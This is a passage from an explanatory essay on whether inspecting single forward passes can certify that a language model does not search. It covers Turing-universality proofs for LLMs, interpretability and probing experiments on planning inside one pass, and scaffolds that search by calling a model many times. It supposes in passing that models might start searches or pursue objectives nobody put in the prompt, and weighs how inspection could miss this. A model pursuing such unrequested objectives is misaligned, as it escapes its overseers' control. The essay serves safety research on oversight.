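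*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) provides a medical example of a useful invariant. The team trained a neural network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. They required the current concentration plus the new dose's peak contribution to stay within a safe limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the dose may add at most 8 at its peak. An automatic verifier can check this condition on the network alone. They then used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the condition keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses, in a simplified model of the body and provided that each dose peaks before the next one. The guarantee extends to repeated doses because the condition restricts the concentration, which is what carries over from one dose to the next.

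Checking each step on its own can miss disasters that arise from how one step affects the next. ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and researchers had compressed an early version of it into 45 small neural networks. Most work on verifying these networks covered single runs, for example whether the network orders a turn when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks together with the equations of flight, working backwards from collisions one second at a time. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft carried out each command instantly and that the intruder flew in a straight line. Even so, their method usually needed less than a minute to find a case in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other.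 In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random testing would hardly have found the cases in which the aircraft start at different heights, since 150 million simulated encounters produced about seven. Bak and Tran's method relied on having a few equations for the aircraft's motion, and nobody has such equations for the users, websites and programs that respond to a language model.

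### A table with thirty entries

A Turing machine shows the difference between a step and the loop clearly because its table of rules can be very short. In 2009 Neary and Woods published a machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Its table has 30 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. One entry stops the machine. Under another, if the machine is in state J and reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and enters state K. No entry generates, scores or compares candidates, so a reader could check the whole table in a few minutes and correctly conclude that no step searches.

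This machine is universal, so it can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape. It can run a chess program that tries out moves, scores the resulting positions and picks the best, though very slowly, or a program that adds two numbers. The table is the same in both cases, so inspecting it cannot show which task the machine is doing. When the machine runs the chess program, the loop searches even though no single step does, so the absence of search in each step does not imply its absence in the loop.

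It would also be hard to certify the loop directly. Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every tape, whether a universal machine will ever stop, and similar results cover most other questions about what such a machine eventually does. These theorems assume an unlimited tape, while real computers and language models with a limited context have limited memory, but they can still run any search that fits in that memory.

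### Lag systems

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that some transformer can simulate a Turing machine, but their proof leaves open whether models that companies have trained can do so. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proves that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro can, with no change to its weights. The proof uses a Lag system, a model of computation that Wang introduced in 1963.

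A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. Each rule here matches two symbols and specifies what to append. At every step, the system finds the rule that matches the first two symbols of the string, appends that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol, so each remaining symbol moves one place closer to the front.

In the following example, the system moves a marker, written as a star, one place to the left. It copies the first symbol to the end, adding a star if the second symbol has one and removing the star if the first has one. If neither has a star, it copies the first symbol unchanged.

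| Step | String before the step | First two symbols | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c* d | a b | a |
| 2 | b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| 3 | c* d a b* | c* d | c |

The string is now d a b* c. The ring has turned, and the star has moved from c to its left neighbour b. If the star marks the head of a Turing machine and the letters are the contents of its tape, the head has moved one cell to the left. Schuurmans and colleagues build a full simulation this way. Each of their symbols consists of a tape symbol, a machine state or a blank, and a marker that controls movement.

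Moving right is much harder, because each rule reads a symbol and its right neighbour but can rewrite only the left one of the pair. Information therefore travels only leftwards. To reach the cell on its right, the marker has to go almost all the way round the ring, and the system needs a way to detect when it has arrived. The construction uses a fast signal and a slow one, which the paper compares to the second hand and the minute hand of a clock. On a string of n symbols, moving the head one cell left takes 2n steps, while moving it one cell right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a left move takes 200 steps and a right move takes 980,400.

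### Checking every rule

Schuurmans and colleagues translated the 15-state machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They assigned a pair of tokens to each symbol and wrote a system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the model's input, containing all the rules. At each step, Gemini received this prompt followed by the next two symbols, and its response was added to the end of the string. They set the sampling temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds so that the same input always produced the same output. When they tested all 2,027 cases, Gemini gave the correct output every time.

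This finite check covers computations of any length. If the string is correct before a step, its first two symbols match one of the 2,027 rules, which the model is known to apply correctly, so the string is also correct after the step. This is the same kind of induction as the one about clean texts. The model therefore applies the rules correctly throughout the loop, but the whole computation can still be a search even if no single step is, because that depends on what someone wrote on the string at the start.

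The check shows what Gemini outputs but not how it computes each output. Some passes may search internally, even though the task only requires finding a rule in a list and copying its right-hand side. Another result in the same paper avoids this doubt by using a 4-gram model, which looks up the last three tokens in a table to get the next one. With the same form of decoding, some 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine. The table is the entire model, so no step involves search.

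Google has since withdrawn the Gemini versions used in this work, so nobody can repeat the check on them. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) therefore repeats it with Llama 4, a Meta model with public weights. The paper translates the same Turing machine more compactly, into 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and again lists all the rules in the system prompt. The team found a wording that worked by automated trial and error, feeding back the rules that the model had got wrong. With the final prompt, Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly.

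They then did the same for networks that had never been trained. A network with random weights cannot follow a system prompt, so they instead trained a codebook, which represents each of the 249 symbols as a vector, and left the network's weights frozen. The aim was for the network, given the vectors for two symbols, to produce an output closest to the vector for the symbol that the matching rule appends. They tried three kinds of network: one based on attention, one recurrent, and one that updates itself as it processes input. With vectors of 64 numbers, they found a working codebook for each of the 30 random initializations of each kind.

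How much of this ability comes from the random network is debatable. The complete list of rules takes about 15,000 bits, and a codebook of 249 vectors with 64 numbers each can hold all of it. The software also uses the codebook at every step to round the network's output to the nearest vector. The random network may do little more than mix two vectors in a fixed way, with the rest of the ability coming from the training of the codebook.

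Both proofs also depend on an unusual form of decoding. A model normally reads the most recent text and continues it. In these proofs it reads two symbols at the front of a long string, and a program appends the model's answer to the end and moves the window forward by one symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as a natural extension of ordinary decoding because the program makes no decisions that depend on the content, though it is still a small scaffold. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem needs no such program, but it applies to an idealized transformer whose weights they chose by hand. So there is no proof yet that a released model, decoded in the ordinary way, is universal.

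### Does universality prove too much?

A defender of certificates can object that these results apply to almost anything, including random networks and 4-gram models. A washing machine's processor could also run a chess search if someone loaded the program, and nobody considers washing machines dangerous for that reason. In both proofs, people wrote the Turing machine, translated it into rules and placed those rules in the prompt or the codebook. Any search that followed, including its objective, would also have come from those people. On this view, universality shows that language models can serve as computers, but not what they do when a user asks for a recipe.

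The objection is right about what the proofs leave out. They show that the loop can search, but not that it does so in ordinary use or that the model would supply its own objective. They also ignore how many tokens the search takes. At two tokens per symbol, Llama 4 or Gemini needs about two million tokens to make one move to the right on a string of 100 symbols. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when a language model fails at planning or logic, one can in principle blame the prompt, since some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. That is true, but a prompt that takes a million steps to work is of little practical use for a task such as planning a journey.

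However, the certificate has the same weakness. If inspecting single passes would clear a random network, a 4-gram table and a trained model alike, then we cannot use the result to tell which of them will search when run. They must differ in something the certificate does not cover. Lewandowski and colleagues call this programmability, meaning how easy it is to find an input that produces a desired behaviour. A random network needs a codebook that takes at least about a thousand rounds of training to find, while a trained model needs a sentence, such as a request to list ten restaurants, rate them and pick the best. In their view, training makes it far easier to get a particular computation out of the loop, but adds nothing to what the loop can compute in principle.

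A washing machine also never loads a chess program by itself. The objection would be much weaker if trained models began searches without anyone describing the procedure to them, and weaker still if they pursued objectives that nobody had put in the prompt. Universality doesn't show whether they do either, so researchers have to run experiments on trained models and look for candidates, evaluations and changes of direction that the user did not ask for.

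### Withholding the loop

If the certificate covers only single passes, a developer could try to offer only single passes. *"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "trivial system" for a program that runs the model once and returns one token. The "trivial++ system" feeds each token back into the model until the model stops, and a customer already gets this from a single request to a commercial text-generation service. Chatbots, web access and agents add further layers.

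The essay mainly argues that alignment is a property of systems, so calling a model aligned is usually a category mistake. Inferring that a system is safe because its model is safe means assuming either that every system containing the model inherits its safety or that people will build only trivial systems. The essay argues that events had already refuted both assumptions by the spring of 2023, citing Auto-GPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue goals that users typed in. Auto-GPT was better evidence against the second assumption than the first, because it showed that people would build such loops immediately, but the essay concedes that none of its applications seemed to work particularly well yet.

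One commenter on the essay suggested that companies show the same gap between parts and whole. Another gave the example of a gym chain that keeps adjusting its telephone menu. The company tends to reverse changes that lead more members to cancel, and it keeps the others. After many rounds the menu is so confusing that few people manage to cancel, although nobody designed it to be. The company has generated, measured and selected options, with the work spread over many employees and months. The essay's author replied that managers often design such obstacles on purpose, and that a company gains nothing by relying on blind trial and error instead. That may be so, but a menu produced by trial and error would be just as annoying for members, and interviewing each employee about their own job might not explain it.

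Withholding the loop is nearly impossible for a general-purpose model, because a chatbot needs it to produce any text longer than one token. If a provider returned only one token per request, a customer could rebuild the loop with a few lines of code that append each token to the text and send it back. If the weights are public, the provider has no control over this. Limiting the number of tokens works somewhat better. As the previous section explained, a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds almost nothing to what a single pass can do, so a model restricted to very short answers stays close to what the certificate covers, as long as nobody chains the answers together.

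The restriction is realistic for some uses. A bank might use a language model to label each payment as suspicious or normal, reading one output token per payment and never feeding it back to the model. A finding about single passes then covers all the model's computation for that payment. But if the bank connects the output to a program that generates many versions of a payment and keeps the one the model labels as least suspicious, the model becomes the evaluator in that program's search.

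Developers could also allow the loop and rely on reading the text it produces, but this helps only to the extent that the text reveals the computation.

### Looking for the parts of a search

Another defence of inspecting single passes is that an inspector could look for the parts of a search instead of a whole search. Whole searches vary widely. One program proposes candidates at random and discards the worst. Gradient descent keeps a single candidate and improves it little by little. Binary search starts with all the options and eliminates half of them at a time. A definition broad enough to include all three gives an inspector little idea of what to look for. The parts are easier to define: generating an option, scoring it, comparing two options, eliminating one, or returning to an earlier one. A single pass may well contain these parts even if it never completes a search.

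For example, an inspector who found the check for visited nodes and the backtracking head in Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network would have good reason to suspect that the network runs depth-first search over many passes, although neither part does so alone. Researchers could also watch for such parts during training. If a check for visited options appeared and a backtracking mechanism appeared later, researchers would have a warning before the complete search worked. Finding one part would also give them a place to start looking for the others.

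Many of the parts have harmless uses. A model has to check what is already in the text to write a shopping list without repeating itself, and it has to compare two numbers to say which of two cities is larger. Even picking the next token involves comparing scores for every token in the vocabulary. Some people would call that a search, although the software that picks the token does the comparing and the options are single tokens instead of plans. The parts are also not always distinct. Merging two options into one has the same result as changing the first and dropping the second, so two inspectors could describe the same mechanism differently.

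The greater difficulty is that a search over many passes may not need any of these parts inside a pass. In the Lag system, each step copies a symbol and perhaps changes its marker. Someone looking for search operations in the 4-gram table would find none, yet the table can run any search if the string contains the right program. A trained model is unlikely to work in such a roundabout way, but it could write search operations out in words. For example, it can eliminate an option by writing "that won't work, because the restaurant is closed on Mondays", and later passes will take that sentence into account like any other statement in the text. The network then needs no mechanism for eliminating options beyond its general ability to read.

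Finding parts of a search is therefore much more informative than failing to find them. Inspecting single passes could still help show how powerful a search across passes would be, because such a search is only as good as its proposals and evaluations. If inspectors could show that a model judges a chess position only by the number of pieces, they would know that any search relying on those judgements will miss a quiet move that wins ten turns later, unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the resulting captures.

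## Experiments on how much search fits inside one forward pass

A certificate of no search is a factual claim about a trained network, and it may be false. Complexity theory allows some search in a single pass on problems of ordinary size, so only experiments can show whether training produces it. Researchers have traced a search algorithm almost completely in one small network. For the largest commercial models, the evidence is mostly how well they answer questions without writing any reasoning.

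### Copies of the evaluator

*Searching for Search* gives the main reason to expect little search in a forward pass. An ordinary transformer's layers don't share weights, so to score candidates one after another, the model would have to learn a separate copy of the scoring circuit for each one. Scoring them in parallel at a single position in the text would also take one copy per candidate, because the activations there go through each layer's weights only once.

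However, every layer applies the same weights at every position. If each of the ten restaurants appears at its own position in the text, one scoring circuit can rate them all at once, and the last position only has to collect the ratings. The argument about copies therefore applies mainly to candidates that do not appear in the text.

An informal experiment from 2024 compared these two cases. The model had to pick the item with the highest value from a list. Each item was an index and some shuffled digits, such as (2, [3, 2, 1]), which is worth 1 because the digit at index 2, counting from 0, is 1. When the instructions came before the list, the model could compute each item's value at that item's position. When the instructions came after the list, the model had to do everything in the last few tokens. In a third condition, it could write out its reasoning.

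GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo both did best with written reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-4 Turbo had some success if the instructions came first, but neither model could do the task if the instructions came last. GPT-4 Turbo also did nearly as badly when it had to look up a single value from memory, so its failure may have had little to do with comparing candidates. Both models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

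The essay *Searching for Search* speculates that search could take another form. When researchers read a transformer's intermediate layers as if they were the last one, they tend to find an early candidate answer that later layers refine. A network could use an early guess to identify a constraint, use the constraint to improve the guess, and repeat this over successive layers, without needing to score a list of candidates.

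### A network that searches from every node at once

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find routes through directed graphs without cycles. The input lists the edges, a start node and a goal node, and the network has to output, in a single forward pass, the next node on a route to the goal. For example, if the edges are 8→3, 8→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, the answer is 3. Nodes 3 and 4 both have outgoing edges, so the network has to look two steps ahead from the start to rule out 4.

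The training data mattered a great deal. Ordinary random graphs usually require one or two steps of look-ahead, and a six-layer network trained on them solved 26 per cent of problems that required five steps. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which every look-ahead was equally common and rules of thumb did not help. A network trained on 883 million of these graphs, with up to 41 nodes each, was right at least 96 per cent of the time at every look-ahead up to 20. Another network, trained only on look-aheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14, but its accuracy fell to about half by 17.

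To find out how the networks did this, the team altered individual attention weights and parts of the input, then reconstructed the computation for each problem from the changes that mattered. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. In a chain A→B→C→D→E, the position for A might first hold B, then B and C, then everything up to E. The range can double with every layer, as in the deeper networks that Ma and Sojoudi constructed. In the network trained on all look-aheads, the team found this algorithm in at least 92 per cent of the problems at each look-ahead they examined, compared with at most 5 per cent in an untrained network.

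Path merging, as Saparov and colleagues call it, avoids the problem of copies. Each node has its own position, so one merging circuit per layer can work for every node.

Whether path merging counts as search depends on how strictly one defines search. The network never lists or scores whole routes, and it also works out what can be reached from nodes irrelevant to the problem. But it chooses a move by its consequences many steps later, which is the main reason search matters for safety. An inspector who looked only for a list of scored routes would have missed path merging.

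A network can also show the mechanism and still fail to solve the problem. In the network trained on ordinary random graphs, the team found path merging in 88 per cent of problems with a look-ahead of five, but the network solved only about a quarter of such problems.

Larger graphs were much harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks for each graph size, each from a different random start, and the chance that a network learned the task fell close to zero as the graphs grew towards 50 nodes. Larger networks did not solve this. When the researchers varied network size from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes, they found no clear relationship between size and the amount of training needed.

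Writing out intermediate steps helped only partly. With them, a three-layer network could learn to continue a depth-first search on graphs of every size tested, so larger graphs didn't require more layers. But the network still struggled more as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce robust search, but allowed that much larger models might behave differently. Their largest network was far smaller than any commercial language model.

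Jenner and colleagues found that the move Leela Chess Zero's network chooses depends on a representation of the best move two turns ahead. The network learned to look ahead even though nobody designed its training data to rule out shortcuts. But looking ahead is useful on almost every move in chess, and much less often in ordinary text.

### Planning ahead in ordinary text

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models, which are open language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They counted a network as planning only if it met two conditions. Its representation of a future word must cause it to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write a context that the word fits, which they call backward planning. A network that reads "The capital of Texas" may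 already represent Austin, but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". An earlier version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, defined planning as something that happens within a single forward pass. This test fits that definition well because the model has to choose the article before the noun appears. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

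To see how the models chose, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate the activity of each MLP into a small number of features, each ideally responding to one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting these planning features to zero made the model get more "an" cases wrong. Multiplying them by five corrected many of its errors and also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The effects were much weaker when the other features could not respond, so the planning features act largely through those features.

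This is planning by a strict standard, but it is hardly search. The circuit contains one planned word and its effect on the choice of article, and Hanna and Ameisen do not describe the model comparing "accountant" with "bookkeeper". Their findings are consistent with a forward pass that does no search.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, which the experiments mostly did not find. Given a first line, the largest model wrote a second line with a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but its circuits showed little planning at the start of that line. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

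Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which counts as forward planning. But the words leading up to the rhyme did not fit the new rhyme any better than the original words had, so there was little sign of backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, a few features did prepare short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night".

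Ma and Rui's experiment on changing Gemma-3-27B's rhymes tests only the first of the two conditions. They call a position a causally active planning site if replacing its activations changes the rhyme, whether or not the words between that position and the rhyme prepare for it.

Models of similar size can also work differently, so finding no sign of planning in one does not show that another lacks it. *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and also to the line break after the first line, where the model can prepare the next rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the words, but it is inactive at the line break, and interventions there do not change the rhyme.

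Probes give similar results for models that write out their reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that these models' hidden states mainly support the next step and contain little about the whole route to the answer, except on simple tasks. We would expect this if most of the planning takes place across passes.

Ordinary training may put little pressure on models to plan. In ordinary training, the correct text replaces the model's own choices, so a badly chosen "a" does not make the next word harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may create more pressure to plan. Commercial models now get a lot of reinforcement learning, so a 14-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to them.

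### Answers without written reasoning

Outsiders generally cannot trace circuits in the largest commercial models, but they can ask for an answer with no reasoning and see what the model gets right. Making sure the model complies is surprisingly difficult. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models not to show any working under any circumstances, and the models still gave long answers about a third of the time. In a large sample of answers to requests for the final answer alone, a language model judge found a reasoning step in 44 to 68 per cent of the long answers, depending on the test, and in at most 1 per cent of the short ones.

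Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after at most 16 further tokens. They compared three conditions on competition mathematics questions that had drawn long answers:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | 17.7% |
| Request for the final answer only | 38.0% |
| Request to reason step by step | 46.9% |

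Much of the models' apparent ability to answer without reasoning came from reasoning they wrote without being asked. The same was true of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off. Written reasoning appeared to add only 2.7 percentage points to its score on competition mathematics compared with asking it to answer directly, but 16.0 points compared with forcing it to. Even the forced condition allows more than one forward pass, since each of the 16 tokens takes a separate pass.

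Written reasoning can make a much bigger difference on problems that need search, as it did for GPT-5.2 in the graph experiments of Tomlinson and colleagues.

Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long people need for the problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high because some of the problems may have been in its training data.

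Subramani reduced that risk in an informal test by making up many of its 24 questions. Some were chains in which each fact leads to the next, and the model had to answer at once. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any run. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport was named after the inventor, and Subramani described the city in increasingly roundabout ways.

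| How the question described the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can do about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra may reach some answers without going through every step.

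These questions measure how many steps fit in a pass, not whether the model compares alternatives during the pass. Each step in the table has one right answer, so a series of lookups is enough. One of the other questions is closer to search, because it gives a coded phrase with its meaning and asks the model to decode a new message, which would probably require trying several rules. Neither model solved it in 20 attempts. A single puzzle is very little evidence, but it suggests that a model can be good at chains of lookups and still fail when it has to find the rule first.

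The meaning of one pass is also less clear for Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to use recurrent depth, in which a network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This weakens the argument about copies, because an evaluator in a repeated layer can run again without a second set of weights. Subramani suspects that the repetition explains much of Astra's improvement, since it gives the network several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but Subramani finds this unconvincing without a specific mechanism.

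### How much a negative result is worth

Saparov and colleagues showed with a few small networks that one forward pass can contain a working search algorithm. Showing that a large language model contains no such algorithm is much harder, partly because their method does not scale. For each altered feature of a single problem, the method needs as many forward passes as the number of layers times the square of the input length. That is about 98,000 passes for six layers and 128 tokens, and it would be eight billion for 80 layers and 10,000 tokens.

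Researchers who study larger models therefore use less demanding methods, which can miss things. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits take the network's attention patterns as given, so they show what information passed between positions but not why the network attended to one position instead of another. In path merging, much of the work is choosing which position to copy the next set of nodes from. A circuit of this kind might show the sets being copied but not how the network selected them.

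Probes can also seem to find a concept that the network doesn't represent. *Searching for Search* discusses probes that could predict "king safety" from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program. The probes may have been detecting something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. Interventions on the activations, like those of Jenner and colleagues on Leela's network, help guard against this mistake.

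If a model has not seen the answers before, tests without written reasoning show how much it can do in one or a few passes, but not how it does it. Failures are harder to interpret because a different prompt may change the result. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, did better when the instructions came before the list. A limit found in one model may also not apply to later ones. Sol almost never answered the Danube questions correctly, but Astra, a later model from the same company, usually did.

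## Outer programs that search by calling a model many times

A scaffold can make a model part of a search even if the model only guesses. People have built such scaffolds since at least 2023, and by 2026 some were proving research-level theorems.

### Generate and test

The simplest of these programs asks the model the same question up to n times and stops when a verifier (whatever judges the answers, such as a test suite for code) accepts one. If each try independently has a probability p of being right, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

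1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 per cent and n = 500, this is about 99.3 per cent. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the system nearly always succeeds, even though the model rarely does on a single attempt.

Some verifiers give each answer a score, and the program returns the best of the n. It is possible to calculate how far this moves the output from what the model would normally write. For any answer, let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower. If the program takes a single answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has u below some value v only if all n do, which happens with probability vⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is the average logarithm of this density. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

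log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 500, this is about 5.2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ties between answers make the true value smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

Picking the best of n answers leaves each forward pass unchanged and makes any given answer at most n times as likely as in a single try. This limit holds for any scoring rule, even one designed to select bad answers. With n = 500, an answer that the model would give once in a million tries is picked at most once in 2,000.

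This is somewhat reassuring about programs that always send the same prompt, but most scaffolds use earlier results to write the next prompt. If a program picks the best of 500 answers and asks the model to build on it, ten times in a row, it can make a particular sequence of picks up to 500¹⁰ times as likely as picking at random would.

### Trees of partial answers

A bad first step can ruin an answer, and a program that tests only finished answers wastes everything the model writes after that step. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had the program evaluate partial answers instead. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The method breaks a solution into "thoughts", which in this game are single lines of arithmetic followed by the numbers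 still to be used, such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)". The program then works as follows:

1. It gives the model the four numbers and asks for possible next lines.
2. For each proposed line, it asks the model whether the numbers left over can still reach 24. The model may try a few sums before it answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times and combines the answers.
3. It keeps the five most promising lines and discards the others, which computer scientists call pruning.
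4. It asks for next lines from each of the five, and continues until it has three lines and can write out the equation.

This is breadth-first search, because the program examines all the candidates at one level before moving to the next. For small crosswords, where a solution takes more steps, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search. The program followed the most promising partial solution until the model rated it impossible, for example because a word would have to start with "tzxc", and then went back to the previous step.

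They tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9% |
| Any of 100 chains correct, with a perfect checker | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one line per level | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five lines per level | 74% |

With p = 4 per cent and n = 100, the formula predicts that at least one chain will succeed in 98 per cent of games, well above the observed 49 per cent. The prediction is too high because p is an average over games. GPT-4 had a reasonable chance at some games and almost none at others, where even a hundred tries helped very little. Around 60 per cent of the chains had already failed after the first line. For example, opening with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

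Searching this way takes many model calls. If the model proposes ten lines for each of the five the program kept, the second level has 50 candidates, and scoring them takes 150 calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such methods, noted that they require a lot of computation when the model runs.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) restated the method in terms of older search algorithms. A*, a classical algorithm, ranks each state by g + h, where g is the cost of reaching it and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution if h never overestimates. In Tree of Thoughts, g is often zero and h is usually the model's estimate of how likely a partial answer is to succeed. None of the implementations in Sharon's survey calculates h from an explicit description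 of the problem, so the guarantee does not apply. Pruning can also discard the only branch that leads to a solution, and a breadth-first program of this kind never returns to a discarded branch.

Sharon describes the model as a stateless component that the search program calls at specific points. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, distinguishes three jobs that a program may give the model: proposing actions, estimating their value and predicting the resulting state. One network can do all three if the program changes the prompt. The program is the best place to learn how such a system searches, because it contains the list of open candidates, the pruning rule and the order of exploration.

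### Searching over ideas and programs

What counts as a step is less obvious for a programming problem than for the Game of 24, because a search could run over tokens, lines or whole programs. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, argue for searching over ideas, because a model that solves the same problem many times tends to produce nearly the same program each time.

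One experiment tested how much the idea behind a solution matters, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 75 problems that it solved only some of the time. For each problem, the model wrote five sketches of a solution and then made 25 attempts to turn each sketch into code. The success rates for individual sketches clustered towards 0 and 100 per cent, so once the model had settled on an idea, further attempts at the code changed little.

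Their method, PlanSearch, therefore varies the ideas. The program asks the model for a few observations about the problem, such as "use binary search", and forms every combination of at most two. Four observations give 11 combinations: the empty one, four single observations and six pairs. For each combination, the program asks for further observations that build on it, and combines those in the same way. If there are four observations every time, this gives 121 combinations. The model turns each one into a plan, and the program tells it that the plan is wrong and asks for another, which doubles the number of plans to 242. Finally, the model translates each plan into code. Many of the observations are false, but this does little harm because their purpose is to make the plans differ.

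Wang and colleagues measured the share of problems for which at least one of 200 programs was correct. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3 per cent with one try, 55.6 per cent with 200 ordinary tries and 77.0 per cent with 200 tries from PlanSearch. The model and the number of programs were the same for the last two figures, so the difference between them shows the effect of varying the ideas. The figures for 200 tries assume that something can recognize the correct program, so a programmer with poor tests would solve fewer problems.

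A model can also write the search program. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, a system in which a "planner" model reads the task and writes a short program that calls smaller "follower" models. If the task is to write a sentence of exactly 18 words with certain words in fixed places, the program might build several sentences in parallel, drop those that break a rule and copy the more promising ones. With a follower of about one billion parameters, DisCIPL matched and sometimes beat GPT-4o and o1, two much larger OpenAI models, on writing tasks with such constraints. The planner writes a new search procedure for each task, so an inspector could not read it in advance.

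Evolutionary loops select among programs over many rounds. In FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), a person supplies a function that scores programs. The scaffold shows the model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one, then runs and scores the result. If the new program works, the scaffold adds it to the collection it uses to build later prompts.

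Researchers used FunSearch on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a grid such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in 2025, can evolve much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying a method from 1969 twice.

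In both cases, ordinary code evaluates the results by counting the points or checking the multiplication, so the model only has to propose changes that are occasionally improvements. Selection accumulates these improvements in the collection of programs, while the model's weights stay the same.

### Many model calls on one proof

Proofs are harder to search for in this way because a half-finished proof has no natural score. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Google Research that uses many model calls for criticism. The scaffold works in stages, from choosing a strategy to writing and checking the full proof, and uses the same procedure at each difficult stage.

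Colosseum started with 32 proposals when choosing a strategy for a problem from TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Each proposal had to list the lemmas it needed, the step most likely to fail and a test that could refute it. The program then used other calls to the model to check each proposal for counterexamples, circular reasoning or misused theorems, and attached the objections to the proposal.

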